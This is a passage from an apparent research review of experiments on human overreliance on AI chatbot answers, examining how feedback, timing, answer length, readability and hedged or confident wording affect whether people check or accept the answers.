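The three experiments varied access to the chatbot, the accuracy of its answers, the time limit, and payment together with feedback, but not the fluency or expressed certainty of the answers. No group saw the same wrong answer in hesitant or clumsy wording, so the experiments can't show whether confident, fluent wording made people more likely to follow it. Shaw and Nave list fluency and the AI's perceived authority only as likely influences on surrender. Their results would look the same if people followed the chatbot because it is usually right about puzzles, because it gave a reason,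 or because they wanted to finish.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people follow a chatbot with and without feedback on the correct answer. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the wrong one 48% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. Feedback therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, although that experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment.

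Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a bare hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", and found it much less persuasive. The hint is about as easy to read and as certain as a sentence can be, so ease and certainty can't explain why the conversations were more persuasive, although they may contribute to the effects of both the hint and the conversations. The conversations added arguments and replies to objections, which a thoughtful person might reasonably find convincing.

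Another sign of reduced deliberation is that people admit ignorance less often. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, where the advice appeared unrequested, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

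People with AI also gave fewer correct answers. Without payment, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some people must have given up a correct answer, or the chance of finding one, by accepting the chatbot's wrong one. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

Three of the experiments offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one, without telling them during the task which answers were correct. In the first, these incentives raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they consulted the AI slightly less often. Incentives can therefore help without feedback, but people with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

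Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That doesn't follow, because participants didn't know it was wrong, and whether delegating is sensible depends on how reliable people have reason to think the advice is. The researchers are more cautious about the role of fluency, which they list as one of three possible explanations, along with trust in AI and the perception that it is easier to commit to an answer that is already there. They leave it to later work to distinguish between the three.

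### When people get access and how much time they have

Zhi and colleagues studied a longer task, in which people had to weigh conflicting evidence. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot running GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

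The essay score was mainly a count of valid arguments. Essays gained extra points for citing documents and judging their trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

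People given 10 minutes wrote the best essays when they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 30 minutes wrote the best essays when they began without it. Zhi and colleagues conclude that early access impairs performance when people have enough time. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single difference between essay scores at 30 minutes was. The evidence on memory is a little stronger. Given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main points of about two documents, compared with about three for people without it.

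The records of what people did are better evidence about deliberation than the scores. Among people who began without the chatbot, those with 30 minutes made around two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than those with 10 minutes. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the increase was 0.3 or less. This group also consulted few additional documents while writing. They seem to have settled on a position early and used the extra time mostly to write it up, even when the chatbot was no longer available.

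People who had 30 minutes and used the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, though both groups made a similar number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of about two arguments for it, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. Seeking counter-arguments is part of deliberation, so the chatbot probably led these people to deliberate more.

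Every group used the same kind of chatbot, so the style of its answers can't by itself explain why timing mattered. That style might still have led people with early access to settle too soon. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so asking them would not have revealed the effect of timing.

### Chatbots compared with web search

In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Of these, 39 used a search engine and 51 used a tool running GPT-3.5 that answered in prose. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 92% and 95%. On the fifth, the tool tended to give the cargo space of one car with its rear seats up instead of folded. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of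 search engine users.

The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked the tool about it again, and they still rated the tool as reliable. People who used the search engine may have been no more careful. They had to visit pages to get the measurements, so they could find the right figure without suspecting anything.

A second experiment, with 120 people, kept the tool's answers the same but coloured some of the numbers in them. Red marked numbers to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the hard choice, 26% of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red markings and 58% of those who also saw green markings for high confidence. The improvement came mostly from people asking further questions. A sign of uncertainty can therefore prompt people to check, although a red highlight is much harder to overlook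 than the word "probably".

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants looked up a topic, such as gardening, with a chatbot or a search engine and then wrote advice about it. Chatbot users spent less time, reported learning less deeply and wrote sparser advice. In a further test described by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from found the chatbot users' advice less helpful.

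Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that the difference in depth of knowledge remained when both groups saw the same facts, which suggests that worse information from the chatbot doesn't explain it. The difference also remained when both groups used Google, one reading links and the other an AI summary. The researchers attribute it to summaries sparing people the work of finding and combining sources. A badly written, heavily hedged summary would spare them that work too. Adding live links didn't solve the problem because, as Melumad explains in an article for ScienceAlert, people who had the summary weren't motivated to look further.

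### Mixed results in reviews

Reviews of AI in education are often more positive. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual habits needed to use chatbots well, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits for achievement and moderate benefits for higher-order reasoning. Results vary widely between studies, though. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials of learning aids built on language models and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. It estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

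In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 15 articles on cognitive overreliance, which was associated with lower cognitive and academic performance. They were looking specifically for harms, so their review is weak evidence about the balance of good and bad effects.

Both sets of findings may be right. A teacher can set up a chatbot to ask questions and hold back solutions, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually gives the answer. Exam results also don't measure how much thought a student gave to each of the chatbot's answers. A student may learn more by immediately accepting a clear, correct explanation than by spending an hour confused.

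### When delegating makes sense

Accepting an answer without checking it can be a good decision. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is better than the person. In their first experiment, people who had a chatbot that was wrong half the time still solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without one. This advantage disappeared only when people received payment and feedback. They then solved 63.3% of puzzles with the chatbot and 64.2% without it.

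Chatbot advice is usually better outside such experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often correctly answered the film questions that the model chosen for the experiment got wrong, although all the newer models failed on the hardest question.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a chatbot gets one question in fifty wrong, and spending ten minutes checking each answer catches half of the mistakes. A user would have to check a hundred answers, which takes nearly 17 hours, to catch one mistake on average. That may be worthwhile for doses of medicine but not for questions about films. Checking less is therefore not bad in itself, and an experiment that plants errors in half the answers makes it seem more harmful than it would usually be.

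To delegate sensibly, people need some idea of which answers to check. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had a slight idea, since they overruled 20.2% of faulty answers and 7.3% of correct ones. The red highlights in the car experiment gave people a better idea of which answers to check.

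## Experiments that vary how easily an answer reads

To test whether easy prose makes people think less, a researcher could write an easy-to-read and an awkward version of the same wrong chatbot answer, keep the claims identical, and count how many readers check each version. Almost no experiments published in 2025 or 2026 do this. Several vary what the researchers call fluency, but the word covers at least five properties: readable wording, coherent structure, length, formatting and a finished look.

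These properties can work against each other. If the chatbot adds three paragraphs about interest to its answer on the credit card, each sentence may be simple, but the answer takes longer to read. A bulleted list is easy to scan but may leave out how one point leads to the next. An experiment that finds an effect of one property is therefore poor evidence about the effects of the others.

### Readable wording

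The largest of these experiments, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), tested comprehension. The researchers used Google's Gemini to simplify 31 difficult passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, with instructions tuned to preserve the original claims. They randomly assigned 4,563 people with no education in the subject to read the original, the simplified version or both. Readers of the simplified version answered 48.2% of the comprehension questions correctly, and readers of the original 44.3%. The gain was largest for medical papers, at 14.6 percentage points.

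Readers of the simplified passages also found the questions easier and were more confident in their answers, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Confidence rose significantly in more subjects than accuracy did, so ease alone may account for some of the added confidence. However, the passages contained no planted errors, and the researchers didn't measure whether readers believed or checked them. Because the simpler wording improved comprehension, it could even help people notice mistakes.

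Markowitz compared summaries of papers from the journal *PNAS* with simpler versions written by a GPT model. According to HackerNoon's *Are AI or Humans More Trustworthy?*, common words made up 77% to 87% of the simpler versions and 46% to 63% of the originals. PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication boosts public trust in scientists* reports that simplification increased trust in the scientists. This is some evidence that readable wording makes people more trusting, but trusting a scientist is different from accepting a particular claim without checking it. The model also rewrote the entire summaries, so vocabulary was probably not the only difference.

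*Lost Before Translation* (2026) has a similar problem. Participants read either original texts about science or versions that had passed from one AI to another about a hundred times. They found the later versions more credible, whether the original was hedged or assertive. The process made hedged language more assertive, which could explain the result for the hedged text, but the assertive text had less hedging to remove, so polish may have some effect of its own. The effect on credibility didn't carry over to what people intended to do.

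Other researchers have claimed an effect of fluency without varying it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, describe a "Fluency Trap", in which users trust well-written falsehoods. They asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were invented but written in the same scholarly style, such as a history of silk under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". When the summaries had no label, the invented ones scored 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

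Every summary in that experiment was fluent, so the results can't show that good prose made the account of the Hua Dynasty believable. The researchers had also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, and someone who knows little about ancient China has no obvious reason to doubt a dynasty's name. The topics may have affected the scores too, because the unlabelled true summaries were all about quantum computing, while the unlabelled made-up ones were about silk and matcha.

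One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed", which fits the researchers' explanation. But a sidebar showing how many claims had support changed the ratings considerably, to 8.08 for true summaries and 3.93 for invented ones. The sidebar was always right, so this result shows that readers can distinguish true summaries from invented ones when they have good information about accuracy, which an ordinary chatbot's prose doesn't give them.

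A text that a formula scores as readable may not feel easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI-written text easier to read than the human-written one in about 70% of pairs. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), AI-written articles scored as harder to read than human-written ones on readability measures. The two studies used different texts, so both results may be right, but researchers running an experiment on ease need to ask their own participants how easy the texts feel.

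### Length

In March 2026, Friedman, Wang and colleagues reported an experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* on whether the length of an answer affects how well people catch errors. They showed 24 professionals 15 items from a modified Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. The answers were 42 to 150 words long and contained step-by-step reasoning followed by a conclusion. The researchers had put an error in the conclusion of seven answers but left the reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each answer was correct.

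The researchers then divided the answers into short, medium and long thirds. The table shows their statistical model's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% (53–85%) | 24.5% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81.1% (72–88%) | 54.2% (36–71%) |
| Long | 79.5% (54–93%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |

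Participants caught the most errors in medium-length answers, though they still missed almost half. Length affected their judgments much less when the answer was correct. With short answers, they accepted incorrect conclusions about as often as correct ones.

A short answer may give readers too little reasoning to compare with the conclusion, while a long one may tire them. The evidence for this is weak, though, because each item had only one answer, at whatever length the model produced, rather than versions at all three lengths. Only seven answers were incorrect, so at least one of the three lengths had no more than two, and a single obvious mistake could have produced much of the advantage for medium answers.

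The confidence intervals for incorrect answers also overlap, and they are probably too narrow because the analysis allowed for differences between questions but not between participants. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate length from reading time, and that accuracy is not a direct measure of how people were thinking.

A better-controlled experiment found that longer answers make people more confident in the chatbot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. Some answers had a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others had a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest had no explanation, only about nine words giving the answer and a level of certainty. The researchers also varied the stated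 certainty and balanced the versions so that different people saw the same question with different kinds of answer.

Participants rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than those with short ones, and answers with short explanations as more likely to be correct than those with none. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When a correct and an incorrect answer are picked at random, the chance that a participant had rated the correct one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

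This is hard to explain by ease of reading, because a long explanation takes more effort to read than nine words. Participants may have taken the extra detail as a sign of knowledge, or the reasons may have persuaded them. People may also not realise that length affects them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), only 26% of participants said they relied on a post's length to judge it, while 79% cited writing style and 96% content.

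Adding an explanation also seems to reduce checking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more confident and more reliant on both correct and incorrect answers. They also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, one of the few results in this area that directly concerns checking. But someone who has just read an explanation has less need to ask for one, so fewer questions don't necessarily mean less thought.

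The content of the added text also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people verify AI answers against a source document. People relied on the AI less when they also had passages retrieved from the document than when they had the document alone, but they relied on the AI more and missed more errors when they had an explanation written by a language model. Both added text to read, but the explanation also included a recommended verdict, which may be why people deferred to it.

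The effect of length can also depend on whether people read or hear the answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), longer explanations helped people judge whether answers were correct when the explanations were shown on a screen, but made them worse at it when the explanations were read aloud. Listeners can't go back over a difficult sentence as readers can.

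People can also trust a longer answer more and remember less of it. *The paradox of information abundance* (2025) compares detailed how-to answers from ChatGPT with concise ones from Google. Participants found ChatGPT's more trustworthy and informative, but they did better on a surprise multiple-choice test after reading Google's. The researchers attribute this partly to fluency, but the answers also differed in content, and a detailed answer contains more to remember.

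### Structure, formatting and a finished look

Researchers have done very little direct testing of how an answer's structure affects scrutiny. An experimenter could shuffle an answer's paragraphs, or remove words such as "because" and "however", and see whether readers check it more. The nearest experiment, *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), found that people trusted an AI tool more when its text appeared on the screen in normal order, at any of three speeds, than when it appeared backwards or in random order. Since a tool that writes backwards looks broken, this result is little help in judging whether readers scrutinise a well-organised answer less than a rambling one.

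The errors that Friedman and colleagues planted in their experiment's answers also made the conclusions contradict the reasoning. Some participants noticed this, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Checking whether an answer is coherent can therefore be a reasonable way to look for errors. A wrong answer might be harder to catch if its reasoning supported its conclusion, but the experiment included no such answers.

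In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether formatting affects trust in AI explanations. They gave 205 people 40 questions with AI answers and explanations, and 30 of the explanations defended a wrong answer. Some explanations were plain text, and others used visual emphasis such as highlights and tables. People trusted the two formats about equally except in mathematics and logic, where they trusted visual emphasis more, perhaps because it made the steps easier to follow. The researchers recorded trust ratings but not whether anyone worked through the steps.

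Citations make an answer look more finished, whether or not anyone reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Because participants chose whether to check, checking may have lowered their trust, or those who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

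Poor presentation may also make people doubt content for reasons other than difficulty. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which reducing a video's clarity lowered viewers' ratings of how easy it was to process from 86.7 to 57.2, and of its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. The number of viewers who thought someone had digitally altered the video rose from 22 to 126, and those who suspected this tended to find it less credible. They may have doubted the video because the blurring looked like tampering, rather than because it was hard to watch. Odd spacing or broken symbols in a chatbot's answer could arouse suspicion in the same way.

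### Ease from an earlier task

If ease makes people less critical, it might affect how they judge whatever they read next. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, Fort and Shulman (2024) tested this with 1,019 people. In half of the conditions, people read an article about technology regulation, written in either simple or difficult words. In the others, they listed either two or eight leaders of technology companies. Everyone then judged the same 20 statements, 12 of which were false.

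The easy tasks felt easier, as intended, but feeling this ease did not by itself make people better or worse at telling true statements from false ones, or more inclined to answer "true". Fort and Shulman did find an indirect effect, in which people who reported more ease also felt that they understood current events better, and people who felt this were slightly more accurate. The estimated gain in accuracy was only 0.01 after the article and 0.02 after the list, on a scale that measures accuracy in standard deviations. The same indirect effect made people slightly more inclined to call statements true.

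Fort and Shulman take the gain as a sign that ease can encourage more careful thinking. The evidence for that is thin, because participants rated their understanding of current events after judging the statements, and those who had found the statements easy to judge may have felt better informed as a result. The study also kept the statements the same, so it tested the effects of an easy task beforehand, not of an answer that reads easily.

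Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, studied how easily people think of reasons, rather than how easily they read a text. If the ease-of-retrieval effect holds, people who easily produce two reasons for believing a headline should find it more credible than people who struggle to produce six. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 128 students wrote two or six reasons for or against each of six ambiguous headlines, three real and three fake.

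Writing six reasons felt harder than writing two (a median of 8.00 out of 9, compared with 6.83), but it didn't change how credible people found the headlines. Whether people argued for or against the headlines did affect credibility, with average ratings of 4.92 out of 9 from those who argued for them and 3.65 from those who argued against them. In the second experiment, 135 students wrote reasons in favour, some with only 20 seconds for each. Neither the number of reasons nor the time limit affected credibility.

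Three features of the experiments limit how much these null results count against the theory. Participants found it hard to produce even two reasons, so the experiments compared a difficult task with a very difficult one. People who wrote six reasons also had more arguments in front of them, which could have offset the effect of the difficulty. And students who had just argued for a headline may have thought that the researchers expected them to believe it. Still, the experiments changed how difficult the task felt without changing beliefs, so a difference in felt ease does not always produce a difference in belief.

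### Hard-to-read type

The claim that difficulty prompts thought came largely from experiments with fonts. Fort and Shulman cite the work by Alter and colleagues on reasoning problems, and an experiment in which Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark. People who read the question in a hard-to-read font were more likely to notice that it should have said Noah. Spotting that error is more like checking a chatbot's answer than solving a reasoning puzzle is, because the mistake is in the text itself.

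The replications that Meyer and colleagues pooled didn't reproduce the result for reasoning problems. People took slightly longer when the text was harder to read, but they may have spent the extra time making out the letters rather than deliberating. These replications used puzzles, so they don't directly refute the finding about Moses, but they are a good reason not to rely on it until it has been replicated. They also give little support to the idea that making a chatbot's text harder to read would make its users more careful.

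### Whether ease affects belief or deliberation

Experiments have not so far shown that making an answer easier to read reliably makes people deliberate less or directly makes them more likely to believe it. The evidence for a direct effect on belief is somewhat stronger. Reber and Schwarz found that trivia statements seemed slightly truer in readable colours, and studies of simplified summaries and AI-polished texts point in the same direction, although those texts differed in more than ease. The evidence for reduced deliberation is weaker because the clearest evidence of less checking comes from adding explanations, which changes what an answer says as well as how it reads.

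Tamayo and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect of wording. Even after pooling the comparable groups from their two experiments, they had enough people to detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The effect of text colour was about 0.13 standard deviations. If the effect of wording is equally small, an experiment comparing two groups on a single score would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

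## Experiments that vary how certain an answer sounds

An experimenter can make an answer sound less certain by changing "Yes" to "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and leaving the rest alone. This makes expressed certainty easier to test than ease of reading. Several experiments also record whether people went on to check the answer, and in some of them expressing doubt reduces overreliance. But hedging helps users only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong, which is hard to achieve.

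### The forms certainty takes

A chatbot can express doubt with a hedge inside a claim, such as "probably", in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but..."), which suggests that the matter itself is unsettled. It can express certainty with emphatic phrases such as "I'm completely sure". It can also state its confidence as a number. Design guidance from Microsoft includes the example "I am 60% confident that", with a warning that measures against overreliance can backfire. Many answers contain no sign of certainty or doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models rarely express their confidence unless prompted.

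*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, reports how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
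| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, but reliance on them differed by 32 percentage points. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference in reliance between phrases that admit doubt and phrases that don't is much too large to be due to chance.

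Rathi and colleagues used a similar task to compare languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and also tested everyone in English. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't judge it on its content.

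People relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They tended to rely even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". Not expressing doubt may therefore affect users at least as much as claiming to be certain. A program that only counted hedges would score both kinds of answer at zero.

Participants also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Hedging is customary in Japanese, so readers may not take a hedge as a sign of real doubt. OpenAI's GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, but this didn't protect users because they discounted the hedges. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers perceived less confidence in the strongest expressions than other groups did. So people may find wording less certain and still rely on it more, although the two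 studies used different phrases and participants.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated the risk of relying on a confident mistake. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers to a set of exam questions were wrong, and people relied on emphatic openings 66.3% of the time, so the estimated risk was 7.5%. In Japanese, it was 11.7%. These are projections, since nobody in the study accepted a wrong answer. They assume that people would rely on right and wrong emphatic answers equally often, which might not be true if people could read the answers.

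### Doubt in answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early experiment with complete answers. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine, which were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

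One group saw answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with one, written in the first person for one group and from a general perspective for the other. The researchers chose these answers at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to include doubt. The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
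|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, general doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately. Doubt expressed in general terms had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

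Later summaries disagree about whether accuracy rose in this experiment. Accuracy was nine percentage points higher in the group that saw first-person doubt than in the group that saw none. Within the first group, people were right on 75.7% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% of those where it didn't, which is not a significant difference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) states that hedging reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy, which fits the comparison within the group but contradicts the one between groups.

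Both results make sense if seeing doubt on some answers made people warier of the others. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. A comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group misses this improvement. The equivalent figure for the general-doubt group was 32.8%, so general doubt doesn't seem to have had the same effect. Kim and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in accuracy.

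### One hundred answers, eighty of them right

The same breakdown can be used to estimate when hedging is worthwhile. When the AI was right, general doubt reduced the share of people who answered correctly from about 95% to 83%. When it was wrong, doubt increased that share from about 33% to 48%. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its users respond to doubt in exactly this way.

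| Answers the chatbot hedges | Users correct where the chatbot is right (of 80) | Users correct where it is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 6.6 | 82.6 |
| All 100 | 66.4 | 9.6 | 76.0 |
| Only the 20 wrong ones | 76.0 | 9.6 | 85.6 |
| 12 wrong ones and 16 right ones | 74.1 | 8.4 | 82.5 |

Hedging every answer prevents three user mistakes but causes almost ten new ones. Hedging every wrong answer and no right ones prevents the same three without causing new ones. In the last row, users do no better than with no hedges, even though the chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones.

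The reason is that most of the answers are right. Hedging a right answer reduces the number of correct responses by 0.12 on average, and hedging a wrong one increases it by 0.15. Hedging therefore increases the total only if more than 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.15), or 44%, of the hedged answers are wrong. In the last row, 12 of the 28 hedged answers, or 43%, are wrong.

First-person doubt did less damage in the experiment. It lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong, so it would improve accuracy overall if more than 26% of the hedged answers were wrong. Only 20% of answers are wrong in the example, so hedging every answer would slightly reduce accuracy even with this wording. Random hedging could help in the experiment because half of the AI's answers there were wrong.

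The example assumes that people respond to each hedge in the same way, however many they see. Users who saw hedges on every answer would probably start to ignore them, which would limit both the harm and the benefit. If users found that hedges usually marked mistakes, they might take hedges more seriously than Kim and colleagues' participants did.

### Placing hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested selective hedging with a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see what it does. An instruction such as "the pink piece" could fit several pieces, so only about 36% of the AI's choices were right. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side. They rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded, and said what they would do next.

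| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message with a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

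With only the original messages, participants accepted wrong choices as readily as right ones. Adding a description of the piece helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong choices reduced their acceptance by a further 21 points, and acceptance of right choices by only 5. Participants who saw the hedges could tell right choices from wrong ones about as well as those who saw the board. The hedges added only about one word to the average message, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

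The researchers knew which choices were wrong, though, and that information isn't available to an ordinary chatbot. They also tried a more realistic version, which added a hedge whenever the AI's stated beliefs about the intended piece were spread over enough alternatives. Wrong choices received 69% of these hedges, but about 64% of all choices were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well.

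With the realistic hedges, people accepted fewer of the AI's right and wrong choices than with a description alone. The drop was larger for right choices, though neither drop was statistically significant. When a right choice came with a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The AI sounded about equally unsure with either kind of hedge, so a rating of how certain it seemed would not have shown which kind helped people.

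Better estimates of uncertainty might solve part of this problem. Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that models internally assigned to their answers with people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be correct. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the models assigned the correct one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct one as more likely to be right only about 59% or 60% of the time, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

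In their second experiment, the model opened its answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each increase in stated certainty clearly raised people's confidence in the answers. To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability, the researchers then analysed only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence corresponded more closely to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

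The simulation is promising, but nobody used a chatbot that behaved this way throughout. Participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions also didn't become more accurate when the wording matched. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of the questions, compared with 39% for the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they don't have a better answer and can't find one.

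### Cues that changed little

Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no significant effect of uncertainty cues on trust among 606 Dutch participants. Everyone watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder asked a chatbot about an emergency. Beforehand, some participants were told that the chatbot was about 75% correct. Others were told this too, and saw its answers in dark blue where it was about 75% certain and light blue where it was about 25% certain. The rest were told nothing about its reliability. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in every group.

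This is weak evidence against the experiments on wording, because the chatbot never said "I'm not sure", and only about half of the people who received just the general statement remembered getting any information about reliability. Among those shown the colours, about 60% remembered. The statement may also have matched what people already believed, since participants in every group, including those given no information about the chatbot's reliability, estimated it at around 70%.

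Trust is also a different outcome from checking, and Kim and colleagues measured both. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less willing to use it, but their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 when it expressed no doubt). A study that measured only those beliefs would have missed the effect on people's answers.

A much larger experiment did find effects of stated confidence, but they were small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Many of the screenshots also indicated high or low confidence with a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or, alongside source icons, a sentence about how far sources agreed.

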